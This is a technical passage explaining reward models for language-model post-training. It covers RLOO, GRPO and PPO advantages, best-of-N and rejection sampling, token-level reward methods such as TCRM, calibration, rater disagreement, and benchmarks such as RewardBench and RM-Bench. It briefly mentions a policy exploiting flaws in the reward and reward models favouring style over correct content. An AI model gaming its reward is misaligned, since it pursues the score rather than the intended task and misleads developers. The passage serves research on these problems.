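Group-based methods need no value model. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage depends on how its score compares with the others. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average score of the other responses. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

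$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j, \qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}.$$

RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage. RLOO normally subtracts the KL penalty from the score before computing the advantage, so the scale of the scores affects the balance between score and penalty. GRPO normally adds the penalty to the loss after normalizing the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change that balance.

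The two reward models in the earlier Peru and winter-poem example differ only in their prompt-specific offsets, so their scores show what each method does to an offset. The table uses population standard deviations and omits the KL terms.

| Response | Score (first / second model) | Whitened over the batch (first / second) | RLOO (both models) | GRPO (both models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, preferred | 3.1 / 0.1 | 1.04 / −0.43 | 0.5 | 1 |
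| Peru, rejected | 2.6 / −0.4 | 0.71 / −0.93 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Poem, preferred | 1.2 / 2.2 | −0.21 / 1.69 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Poem, rejected | −0.8 / 0.2 | −1.54 / −0.33 | −2.0 | −1 |

RLOO and GRPO remove the offset completely, but whitening the scores over the batch, subtracting the same constant from all of them, or multiplying them all by the same constant does not. Training on the first model's whitened scores would make both Peru answers more probable, including the worse one, while training on the second model's would make both less probable.

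Over many samples these shared pushes largely cancel and leave mostly noise, because a policy cannot make every response to a prompt more probable at once. A value model also removes the offset once it has learned it, but until then the offset can affect PPO. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes PPO's policy gradient, even though the best policy stays the same. With $\lambda = 0.95$, for example, an unlearned offset of 3 adds 1.80 to the advantage of a token ten positions before the end but only 0.39 to one forty positions before it, so a positive offset would favour stopping early.

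GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so its advantages don't reflect how far apart the rewards are. In the table, the two poems' scores differ four times as much as the two Peru answers' scores, but the advantages in the last column are the same. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, which GRPO turns into identical advantages. The paper's method subtracts the mean but multiplies by a fixed factor of 6 instead of dividing. This seems sensible for learned scores, since a very small gap may be only the reward model's error, and GRPO would magnify it.

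The case for dividing by the standard deviation is stronger when a checker gives 0 or 1. Lambert points out that if only one or two attempts at a hard problem succeed, the standard deviation is low, so dividing by it gives those rare successes more weight. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on a reasoning model, compared normalising over a minibatch, over a group and not at all, and found no significant difference in performance or in the growth of response length. That result may not apply to scalar reward models, whose offsets and scales vary more than a checker's output.

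Some developers prefer batch statistics for a different reason. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning, cites the argument behind REINFORCE++, which normalises over the whole batch. The argument is that when the responses to a prompt are all similar, comparing them only with each other can encourage the policy to exploit flaws in the reward.

### Best-of-N and rejection sampling

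Best-of-N sampling generates $N$ responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, without training the policy. Lambert says the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques to apply more computation to a question.

Because only the order of the scores matters, even a sigmoid is harmless here unless rounding creates ties.

Best-of-N also moves the output away from the starting model, by an amount that depends only on $N$ if no two responses tie. Suppose $u$ is the share of the model's responses that score below a given one. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of that response by about $N u^{N-1}$, so the KL divergence is

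$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For $N = 16$, the divergence is 1.84, while two of Huang and colleagues' PPO runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached about 50 and 85. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $N$, best-of-N is a mild form of optimisation, but it multiplies the compute needed for every answer by $N$.

Rejection sampling fine-tunes the policy on its highest-scoring responses, so the extra sampling and scoring happen only during training. Lambert reports that successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, with sampling temperatures typically between 0.7 and 1.0.

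An offset shared by all of a prompt's scores affects which responses are kept only if they are compared with responses to other prompts. Lambert's example has five prompts with four responses each. Keeping the best response to each prompt gives one response per prompt, while keeping the five highest scores overall gives two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. If the reward model had added 1 to every score for the fifth prompt, the choice per prompt would be the same, but all four responses to that prompt would be among the five kept overall. Lambert suggests testing either method against a random selection of the same size to see whether the reward model helps at all.

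### Filtering data across prompts

Filtering a large dataset usually means comparing responses to different prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss never trains a reward model to do. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, nevertheless found that removing each prompt's offset made filtering worse.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored four responses to each of 378 prompts with six open reward models and kept the top 30% of all responses by each model's score. People had rated every response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected sets had average ratings from 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for a selection by the ratings themselves. The researchers then estimated each prompt's offset from the average score of twelve separately generated responses and subtracted it from the scores. The order within each prompt stayed the same, but the average rating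 of the selected set fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

A prompt's average score is therefore informative, even though comparison data don't determine it. The two largest losses were in models trained only on comparisons. One likely reason is that the same weights score every prompt, so features that distinguish good responses from bad ones within a prompt also raise or lower the scores of all its responses. Subtracting the average discards this information and treats the best of four poor answers like the best of four good ones.

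The result doesn't prove that selecting by raw score gives better training data. Subtracting the average shifted selection away from prompts with highly rated responses and towards prompts with low-rated ones. A policy may most need training on that second group, and the ratings of the selected responses don't measure how much it would learn from them.

Training on absolute ratings can make scores more comparable across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on groups of four rated responses, with or without a term that pulled the group's average score towards its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained with this term selected responses rated 0.12 points higher on held-out prompts, but were slightly less accurate at ranking responses within a prompt (75.3% against 76.1%). A developer choosing between these models by pairwise accuracy would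 therefore pick the worse one for filtering.

### What each use needs from the score

| Use | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N, or keeping the best response per prompt | Order within a prompt |
| GRPO | Relative sizes of the differences within a prompt |
| RLOO | Differences within a prompt, and their scale relative to $\beta$ |
| PPO | The same as RLOO, plus the absolute level until the value model has learned it |
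| Keeping the highest scores across prompts | Order across prompts, including each prompt's offset |
| Keeping every response above a fixed score | Absolute level |
| A fixed score for responses with no EOS token | Absolute level, even with RLOO or GRPO |

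## Scoring every token instead of only the last

If a reward model gave a meaningful score at every token, developers could see where a response went wrong, and a program could stop generating a poor response early.

### Three numbers for an unfinished response

Suppose a language model has to find x, given that x + y = 3 and x = y + 1. It correctly derives 2y = 2, but then writes "so y = 2" and concludes that x = 2 + 1 = 3. A program could read any of three numbers at the end of each step, and papers often confuse them.

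The output of an ordinary reward model at that point is whatever the head happens to compute, because training fits only the last token.

A value model predicts the final score from the text so far:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) \mid x, y_{\le t}\right].$$

Its output should fall at "so y = 2" and stay low, because most continuations from there end in a wrong answer. The expected score depends on which policy generates the continuation. Suppose a finished proof scores 3 and a failed one −1. If a strong policy completes a half-written proof 80% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time, its value is 2.2 under the strong policy and −0.2 under the weak one.

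A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually after training on labels that mark steps as right or wrong. If a solution wrongly concludes "so y = 2", the model should mark that step as an error. The next step, x = 2 + 1, is harder to label because it follows correctly from a wrong value.

A step's effect on the value can differ from the step's quality. A valid step towards a dead end lowers the value, while an error that the policy nearly always corrects barely changes it. Some papers nevertheless call a value a "process reward". *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), for example, defines the process reward as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the steps so far.

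### What the untrained outputs contain

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on full responses can assign any value to partial ones. For example, a model could fit the training comparisons perfectly while outputting zero at every token before the last.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested seven ordinary reward models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters by reading their output halfway through each response in a pair. The preferred response had the higher output in 48.0% to 60.1% of pairs, depending on the model, where guessing gives 50%. At the last token, the same models reached 83.9% to 93.5% accuracy.

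Methods that search for high-scoring responses benefit more from partial scores. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) generated 1,000 responses to a prompt and scored each one after 256 tokens and again when it was complete. The two scores were substantially correlated. For a prompt asking how to steal money from a bank account, a refusal scored 2.92 when partial and 8.19 when complete, while a response that began to explain the method scored −1.88 and −0.50. The paper's algorithm repeatedly drops the responses with the lowest partial scores. On one GPU, it reached scores that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match.

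In a test on 50 prompts, *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) also found that the correlation between partial and final scores rises steadily over the response. *TreeBoN* (2024), however, tracked scores sentence by sentence and found them so erratic that a response with a low partial score could still finish with a very high one.

Where the text breaks off may explain some of the disagreement. In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) cut responses where the language model is unusually uncertain about the next token, which tends to happen at the start of a new phrase. Scores at these points were nearly as accurate as scores for full responses. How the text is submitted could also matter. A search program may pass a partial response to the reward model as if it were finished, and the chat template may then add the end-of-turn token, where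 the head was trained to produce its score. Nikulkov instead read the raw output in the middle of the text. None of these experiments isolates the effect of this difference.

The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a real network computes partial and full scores with the same weights, so some of what it learns about full responses carries over to partial ones. To make partial scores reliable, Rashid and colleagues train on them directly. They cut both responses in a pair to the same length, give the cut versions the original preference label, and apply the Bradley–Terry loss at every length. With enough data, the difference between two partial scores then gives the probability that a response starting the first way is preferred to one starting the second way.

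### Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling

Nikulkov's method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), trains each intermediate output to predict the model's own final score. It needs no new labels and no change to the architecture. With $r_k$ for the output at token $k$ and $r_K$ for the final score, it adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss for each response in a pair:

$$0.01 \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left(r_k - \mathrm{sg}[r_K]\right)^2 \;+\; 0.1 \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(r_{k-1} - \mathrm{sg}[r_k]\right)^2.$$

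The lookahead term, on the left, pulls every output towards the final score, and the smoothness term pulls each output towards the next one. The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, treats its argument as a fixed number, so the earlier output moves towards the later one and not the reverse.

Suppose four training responses begin "The capital is". Three continue with "Canberra" and get a final score of 3, and one continues with "Sydney" and gets −1. With causal attention, the model must give the same output at "is" in all four. The total squared error there is smallest when that output is the mean of the four scores, 2. The output should then rise by 1 at "Canberra" or fall by 3 at "Sydney".

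In general, let $m$ be the expected final score given the text so far, and $f$ any other prediction from the same text. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r_K - f)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(r_K - m)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(m - f)^2\right].$$

The cross term vanishes because $r_K - m$ averages to zero for every beginning. Only the last term depends on $f$, and it is smallest when $f = m$, so the conditional expectation $m$ minimises the lookahead term.

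The smoothness term leads to the same answer one token at a time. The output just before the end is trained to predict the expected final score, the one before that is trained to predict the expected value of this prediction, and so on back to the start. An average of averages, each weighted by its probability, is the overall average, so every output again equals the expected final score. This argument needs the stop-gradient because, if both neighbours could move, the best output would lie halfway between the previous output and the expected next one, which would blur real jumps such as the one at "Sydney".

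These are the two standard ways to train a value model. Monte Carlo learning fits each prediction to the reward that eventually arrives, and temporal-difference learning fits it to the model's own prediction one step later. When the only reward comes at the last token and there is no discounting, the two losses have the same form as TCRM's terms. But a value model normally learns from a reward that another model or a program supplies, while TCRM learns from its own final output. If that output is wrong, training fits the earlier outputs to a wrong score.

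In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the two terms worked better together than alone. Halfway through a response, accuracy was 61.1% with only the smoothness term at its usual weight, 77.9% with only the lookahead term, and 84.7% with both. The weights have to stay small because all the outputs share the same network. Raising the lookahead weight from 0.01 to 1 cut final accuracy from 92.7% to 72.8%.

Most of the published results for the lookahead term contradict Nikulkov's claim that final accuracy falls faster without the stop-gradient. At a weight of 0.1, final accuracy was 88.3% with the stop-gradient and 90.8% without it. The labels on the two sets of results may be swapped. If they aren't, the experiments don't support using the stop-gradient.

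### Accuracy from half a response

Nikulkov trained the models on a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs and held out a tenth for testing. The table gives pairwise accuracy at the end of the response and halfway through it, and includes the implicit scores of models trained with DPO.

| Base model | Ordinary, end / halfway | TCRM, end / halfway | DPO, end / halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 / 48.0 | 84.2 / 63.5 | 78.2 / 73.6 |
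| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 / 52.3 | 86.5 / 57.6 | 79.8 / 75.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 / 52.0 | 90.4 / 74.3 | 83.0 / 77.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 / 60.1 | 93.6 / 88.7 | 83.4 / 79.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 / 60.1 | 93.6 / 88.9 | 82.6 / 78.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 / 51.1 | 92.5 / 84.7 | 84.4 / 79.8 |

On the largest model, TCRM raised halfway accuracy from 60.1% to 88.9% and left final accuracy nearly unchanged. At 1.7 billion parameters, the halfway gain was only about five points. The two largest models also trained with smaller batches, which may explain part of the jump between 8 and 14 billion.

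How accurately a reward model can score half a response also depends on the data. On the Helpful-Harmless dataset, TCRM's accuracy was 66.1% halfway through the response and 72.5% at the end.

The outputs can also show where a response goes wrong. Nikulkov asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and scored a response with 10 in place of 8. TCRM's output dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the later, correct numbers. The ordinary model's outputs were too noisy to show the error.

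Nikulkov also tested whether the outputs are conditional expectations of the final score. Early in a response, they were too low for responses that people preferred and too high for those they rejected. A perfect predictor would show the same pattern, because the early text doesn't settle which response people will prefer. But the remaining error was also positively correlated with the current output. When the output was high, the final score tended to be higher still, so the model was not using all the information in the text so far. The outputs therefore only approximate the expected final score.

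### Finding errors in mathematical reasoning

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution to a mathematics problem, or recognise that every step is right. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model that calls every solution correct gets zero.

For this test, Nikulkov trained an 8-billion-parameter TCRM on mathematical solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right. A step counted as wrong if the score fell too far between its start and its end. The TCRM's average F1 was 44.9, compared with 78.3 for a 72-billion-parameter process reward model trained on step labels. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family as the larger one scored 73.5, so size explains little of the gap. But two other 8-billion-parameter models trained on step labels scored below 30, so such labels don't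 guarantee a good result.

TCRM had the highest average among models trained only on final answers, ahead of the best DPO-based model at 43.2. But this lead depends on GSM8K, which is one of the four problem sets in the average and the one Nikulkov used to choose each method's decision rule. On the other three sets, TCRM averages 36.9, while a variant of the DPO-based model that leaves out the starting model's probabilities averages 37.8.

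The training data mattered much more than this choice between methods. A TCRM trained on the general preference pairs scored only 23.7. It had learned to predict which response people would prefer, and that skill does not reliably identify the wrong line of algebra.

### One model as both reward model and value model

A TCRM can serve as PPO's value model from the first step. In Nikulkov's experiments, a value model that started from an ordinary reward model took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate.

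Nikulkov trained a Llama 3.1 8B policy with PPO in several ways. In the least resource-intensive setup, one frozen TCRM supplied both the final score and the value predictions. Peak GPU memory fell from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes, or 27%, and the time per training step fell by 19%. A separate reward model gave similar scores to responses from this policy and from one trained with regular PPO.

The direct comparison of response quality used a different version, which trains a small adapter on top of the frozen TCRM. That version saved the same amount of memory but took 2% longer per step. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro, preferred its responses on 33.7% of 1,000 prompts and those from regular PPO on 34.3%. The remaining prompts were ties or had verdicts that changed with the order of the responses. This is good evidence against a large loss of quality, but a sample this size could miss a difference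 of a few percentage points.

Nikulkov also tried freezing the policy for 25 steps while an ordinary value model trained, and the resulting policy was worse. Yuan and colleagues had found a similar warm-up essential for long chains of reasoning. Nikulkov's responses were at most 1,024 tokens, and the run used $\lambda = 1$, which passes the full final reward to every token. A poor starting value model probably did less harm under those conditions, so the warm-up hurt more than it helped.

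A frozen TCRM has a built-in weakness as a value model. It predicts how a response would continue if it came from the training data, and that prediction can become inaccurate as PPO changes the policy. The frozen TCRM worked in this experiment, but Nikulkov trained for only one pass over the prompts, and a longer run could move the policy further from the training data.

### The scores implied by direct preference optimisation

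DPO's implicit score adds up a log-probability ratio for each token, so stopping the sum early gives a useful score for a partial response. In the table above, DPO beats TCRM halfway through the response on the three smallest models but falls behind on the others. On complete responses, DPO is less accurate than the ordinary reward model, by 5.7 points at 0.6 billion parameters and 10.9 points at 32 billion. The drop that Huang and colleagues saw on summaries also occurred with all four of their random seeds. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, measured an average drop in accuracy of 3%, and a maximum of 7%, across five settings where the test data differed from the training data.

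Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the gap to DPO's dependence on exact wording. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of its alternatives, so training that rewards "I agree" can lower the score of "I concur". A scalar reward head instead scores the hidden state, which is often similar for sentences with similar meanings.

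To test this, they trained both kinds of model to prefer four responses expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, models with a scalar head were right every time, while the implicit scores were right only about 2% of the time.

The difference was smaller on ordinary chat data, where scalar heads reached 75.2% accuracy and implicit scores 64.6%. When models trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code, implicit scores did better, with 72.0% accuracy compared with 62.1% for scalar heads. Dependence on wording therefore can't be the only difference between the two methods.

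Huang and colleagues suspected that DPO loses accuracy partly because its loss covers every token. Razin and colleagues tested a related idea by training scalar heads on the hidden states of all intermediate tokens, and found that this did not explain DPO's lower accuracy. TCRM also suggests that training on every token is not the cause, since it trains the output at every token and keeps its final accuracy.

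### Dividing the final score by attention

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the reward model's final score among the response tokens without changing the model. The method, Attention Based Credit, takes the last token's attention weights on each response token in the final layer, averages them over the attention heads and rescales them to sum to one. Each token's reward is its weight times the score. If "Lost my keys" plus EOS scores 1.50 and the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the four rewards are 0.15, 0.15, 0.90 and 0.30.

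The rewards still add up to 1.50, so without discounting, every response has the same total as before and the best policy doesn't change. Training can be easier, though, because some of the reward now arrives close to each token.

In a dialogue experiment with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the average reward during training was 6.55 with this method and 5.78 when the whole score was given at the end. An automated judge preferred the new method's responses 69% of the time. But dividing the score equally among the tokens gave an average reward of 6.44, so most of the gain in reward came from spreading the score out, not from the attention weights. On summarisation, the results were too close to distinguish the three methods.

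Attention weights show which positions the model drew on, but not whether they helped or hurt the score. They are never negative, so all the tokens in a response get rewards of the same sign. In a response with a negative score, the method penalises a correct sentence that attracts attention along with the mistake. This makes it a poor way to find errors. When Nikulkov applied it to the mathematics TCRM, it scored 24.7 on ProcessBench, compared with 44.9 for the same model's own outputs.

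*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) measures influence more directly, by estimating how much a process reward model's score would change if a blank token replaced each token in turn. An approximation gives the estimates for all tokens from one forward and one backward pass. Policies trained with these estimates as token rewards matched the best accuracy of policies trained on final outcomes in a quarter to a third of the training steps. The method still needs a process reward model that judges individual reasoning steps reliably on the task.

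Levine (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, gives the value model other attempts at the task and their rewards, along with the partial response. The model's predictions become more accurate as the number of attempts grows. If those attempts come from the current policy, they also contain information about how that policy tends to finish responses, which a frozen TCRM cannot learn.

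## Measuring a reward model: pairwise accuracy, calibration and benchmarks

Developers usually test a reward model on response pairs it was not trained on and measure its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly.

### Accuracy, margin and calibration

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which score is higher. The margin of a pair, $r_c - r_r$, is the preferred response's score minus the other response's score, and it is negative when the model ranks the pair wrongly. (In Llama 2's loss, "margin" instead means a target gap that the developers chose.) Calibration is how well the probabilities implied by the score gaps match people's choices.

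Suppose models A and B are each tested on thousands of pairs of responses and rank 80% of the pairs correctly. The scores for the two responses in a pair always differ by 1.39 under model A and by 4 under model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Mean margin | 0.83 | 2.40 |
| Predicted preference for the higher-scored response | 80% | 98% |
| Mean Bradley–Terry loss | 0.50 | 0.82 |
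| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.19 |

A is perfectly calibrated because it predicts an 80% preference and is right 80% of the time. B is so overconfident that its loss is higher than 0.69, the loss of a model that gives every response the same score. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), penalises confident mistakes less, but A still scores better on it.

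A larger mean margin is therefore not an improvement in itself. Dividing all of B's scores by 2.9 would give it A's margins and calibration without changing its accuracy. The difference in scale would not affect best-of-N, but in RLHF with a fixed $\beta$ it would weaken the KL penalty relative to B's reward.

### How disagreement among raters limits accuracy

When people disagree about a pair, no model can predict every label. If a share $q$ of raters prefers the more popular response, a model does best by picking that response, which matches a randomly chosen rater's choice with probability $q$. Two random raters agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so a measured agreement rate roughly indicates the highest accuracy a model could reach.

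Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally contentious, each rater would choose the more popular response 84% of the time, so a reward model could predict at most 84% of their choices. If raters were instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would still agree 73% of the time, but the maximum accuracy would be only 73%. Other mixtures with the same agreement rate give a maximum between these two. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 63% for Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, which puts the maximum between 63% and 75%. These limits apply to predicting one rater's choice; the majority choice of several raters is easier to predict.

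Much of the disagreement seems to reflect real differences in judgment. Wang and colleagues examined HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people rated each response from 0 to 4. Helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of responses, and 24% of responses received both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, where several people compared the same two responses, raters took opposite sides on 46% of pairs when judging overall quality but agreed completely on 87% when judging harmlessness. A single accuracy figure for "human preference" therefore depends heavily on what the raters were judging.

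A scalar reward model gives a response a single score even when people disagree about it. Wang and colleagues replaced the scalar head with a small diffusion model, which turns random noise into a possible score, and drew 32 scores for each response. The more the scores of two responses overlap, the less certain the comparison. On RMB, a reward-model benchmark, skipping the least certain 30% of pairs raised accuracy on the rest from 80.8% to 88.1% for helpfulness and from 74.0% to 78.5% for harmlessness. Developers can try the same with a scalar model by skipping the pairs with the smallest score gaps.

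Benchmark designers can also remove pairs that raters disagree on. *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, which tests models that judge text and images, keeps only pairs with strong agreement among experts. People score above 90% on it, while leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66% to 75%, so rater disagreement cannot explain most of the gap.

### Results on summaries

Huang and colleagues measured validation accuracies of 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% for reward models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The second increase in size improved accuracy about half as much as the first. If raters of these summaries agreed about as often as Ouyang and colleagues' labellers did, the largest model may be anywhere from a few points to 15 points below the maximum achievable accuracy.

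Accuracy varied far more between batches of annotations than between model sizes. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 50.8% on one batch, no better than guessing, and 77.1% on another, where it beat both larger models (70.8% and 74.5%). Even the largest model ranged from 63.4% to 77.1% across batches. A developer who tested on only one batch could easily pick the wrong model.

The validation labels include a rating from 1 to 9, which Huang and colleagues interpret as the rater's confidence. They were surprised to find high accuracy at both ends of the scale. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results were:

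| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.5 | 71.8 | 67.4 | 58.9 | 58.1 | 65.5 | 70.4 | 76.5 |

A rating of 1 probably means a strong preference for one summary, 9 a strong preference for the other, and 5 no preference. That would explain why 5 is missing and why accuracy falls towards the middle from both sides. If so, the model is right nearly four times in five when the rater saw a clear difference, but not much better than chance when the rater barely had a preference.

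To check calibration, Huang and colleagues grouped pairs by score gap and plotted each group's accuracy against the logistic curve that a perfectly calibrated model would follow. Rankings were more accurate when the gap was larger, but the points did not follow the curve closely, and they call the models under-calibrated. They suspect that the diversity of the validation set and the differences between batches caused this. The 98.9% preference that the largest model predicts for the PPO summary of the Reddit post is therefore better read as "very likely" than as odds of 93 to 1.

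Huang and colleagues also compared the reward models' choices with those of GPT-3.5. The two larger models agreed with it on 73% and 77% of pairs, but the smallest agreed on only about 40%. They conclude that the smallest model had learned different preferences. Such low agreement is strange for a model that matches people's choices 63% of the time, and a fault in the comparison could also explain it.

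### RewardBench and RM-Bench

*RewardBench* (Lambert et al., 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected response, in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Some pairs have a verifiable difference, such as a bug in one of two programs. Others pair a response from a strong language model with one from a weak model, which makes them easier than they look. In the easiest chat subset, the prompt and preferred response together average 591 tokens, compared with 167 for the prompt and rejected response, so always choosing the longer response would score well there.

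Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, argue that a reward model can pass such tests by recognising the style of a powerful language model. Their benchmark has 1,327 prompts. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the responses, good and bad, except the harmful answers in the safety domain, which came from an uncensored model. For chat, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into correct answers, and human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several answers and used the known solutions or unit tests to find a correct one and an incorrect one.

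In one example, the question is about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to an answer that correctly says the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same answer with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66.

To measure this effect of style, GPT-4o rewrote every response so that there were three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing each version of the good response with each version of the bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt:

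| | Bad: concise | Bad: detailed | Bad: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Good: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Good: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A model that always chose the more elaborate style would get all of the easy comparisons right and all of the hard ones wrong. In 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.1% overall but only 46.6% on the hard comparisons. It could often tell good content from bad, but when the worse response had the more elaborate style, it chose that response slightly more than half the time.

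### Preference Proxy Evaluations

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) object to two common shortcuts, labels written by language models and errors inserted on purpose, because both can introduce biases that a reward model would not encounter in training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has one part based on human votes and one based on checkable answers.

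The human part of PPE contains 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read responses from two anonymous language models and vote for one. The votes come from 6,120 people, and the prompts are in more than 121 languages, with just over half in English. Frick and colleagues measure pairwise accuracy, excluding ties, and test whether the reward model ranks the 20 language models in the same order as the voters do. They also use a Brier score, which penalises overconfidence and is unusual in such benchmarks.

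For the correctness part, Frick and colleagues took 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following. One of four language models answered each prompt 32 times, and the benchmark's own checker marked every answer right or wrong. They normally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. The wrong answers are mistakes that language models make naturally. The right and wrong answers to a prompt come from the same model, so its general style reveals little about which are correct.

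With 32 answers per prompt, Frick and colleagues can also simulate best-of-N for every N up to 32 and measure how often the selected answer is correct.

The pairwise accuracy test used five pairs of answers per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer. The best reward model in 2024, the 70-billion-parameter Athene-RM, averaged 69%, and no model exceeded 63% on the science questions. A baseline that judged by verbosity alone got 46%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 68% with one set of judging instructions and 59% with another, so a generative judge's score depends on its prompt as well as the model.

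### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original RewardBench, partly because of its format. In five of its six domains, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the correct one highest, so guessing gives 25%. A model that scores the correct response above each wrong one 90% of the time can get anywhere from 70%, if its mistakes all fall on different prompts, to 90%, if they fall on the same ones. Reward models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original, and the format probably accounts for some of that.

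| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected responses | How the designers checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, some natural and some requested | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction-following | 160 | They break a constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u" | Programs, then people |
| Math | 183 | Wrong answers | Majority vote among models' answers, then people |
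| Safety | 450 | They comply when they should refuse | A language model with written rules, then people |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | The designers checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to questions with several right ones | People |

In a Factuality example about cricket, one rejected response describes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes in Test matches. In the instruction-following domain, all four responses to a prompt come from the same language model. If they came from different models, a reward model might have to compare a well-written response that breaks the constraint with a poor one that follows it, and it would be unclear which should score higher.

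#### The Ties domain

A typical question in this domain is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. A good reward model should score all of them above any wrong answer, and should not strongly prefer "red" to "indigo". The Ties score is a weighted combination of two tests. In the accuracy test, every right answer must score higher than every wrong one. In the margin test, the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones:

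$$\min_{\text{right}} r - \max_{\text{wrong}} r \;>\; \max_{\text{right}} r - \min_{\text{right}} r.$$

Here are invented scores from three reward models, with "brown" as the highest-scoring wrong answer:

| | Red | Green | Indigo | Brown | Gap between right and wrong | Spread among right answers | Accuracy test | Margin test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 | Pass | Pass |
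| Model D | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.8 | Pass | Fail |
| Model E | 5.0 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 3.2 | Fail | Fail |

D would do as well as C on a test with one right answer and three wrong ones. But D's scores imply that 98% of people would prefer "red" to "indigo", and only 55% would prefer "indigo" to "brown". A policy trained on these scores would gain much more reward by switching from "indigo" to "red" than from "brown" to "indigo". Malik and colleagues designed the margin test to detect this problem, because training on such scores would reduce the variety of right answers more than it improved correctness.

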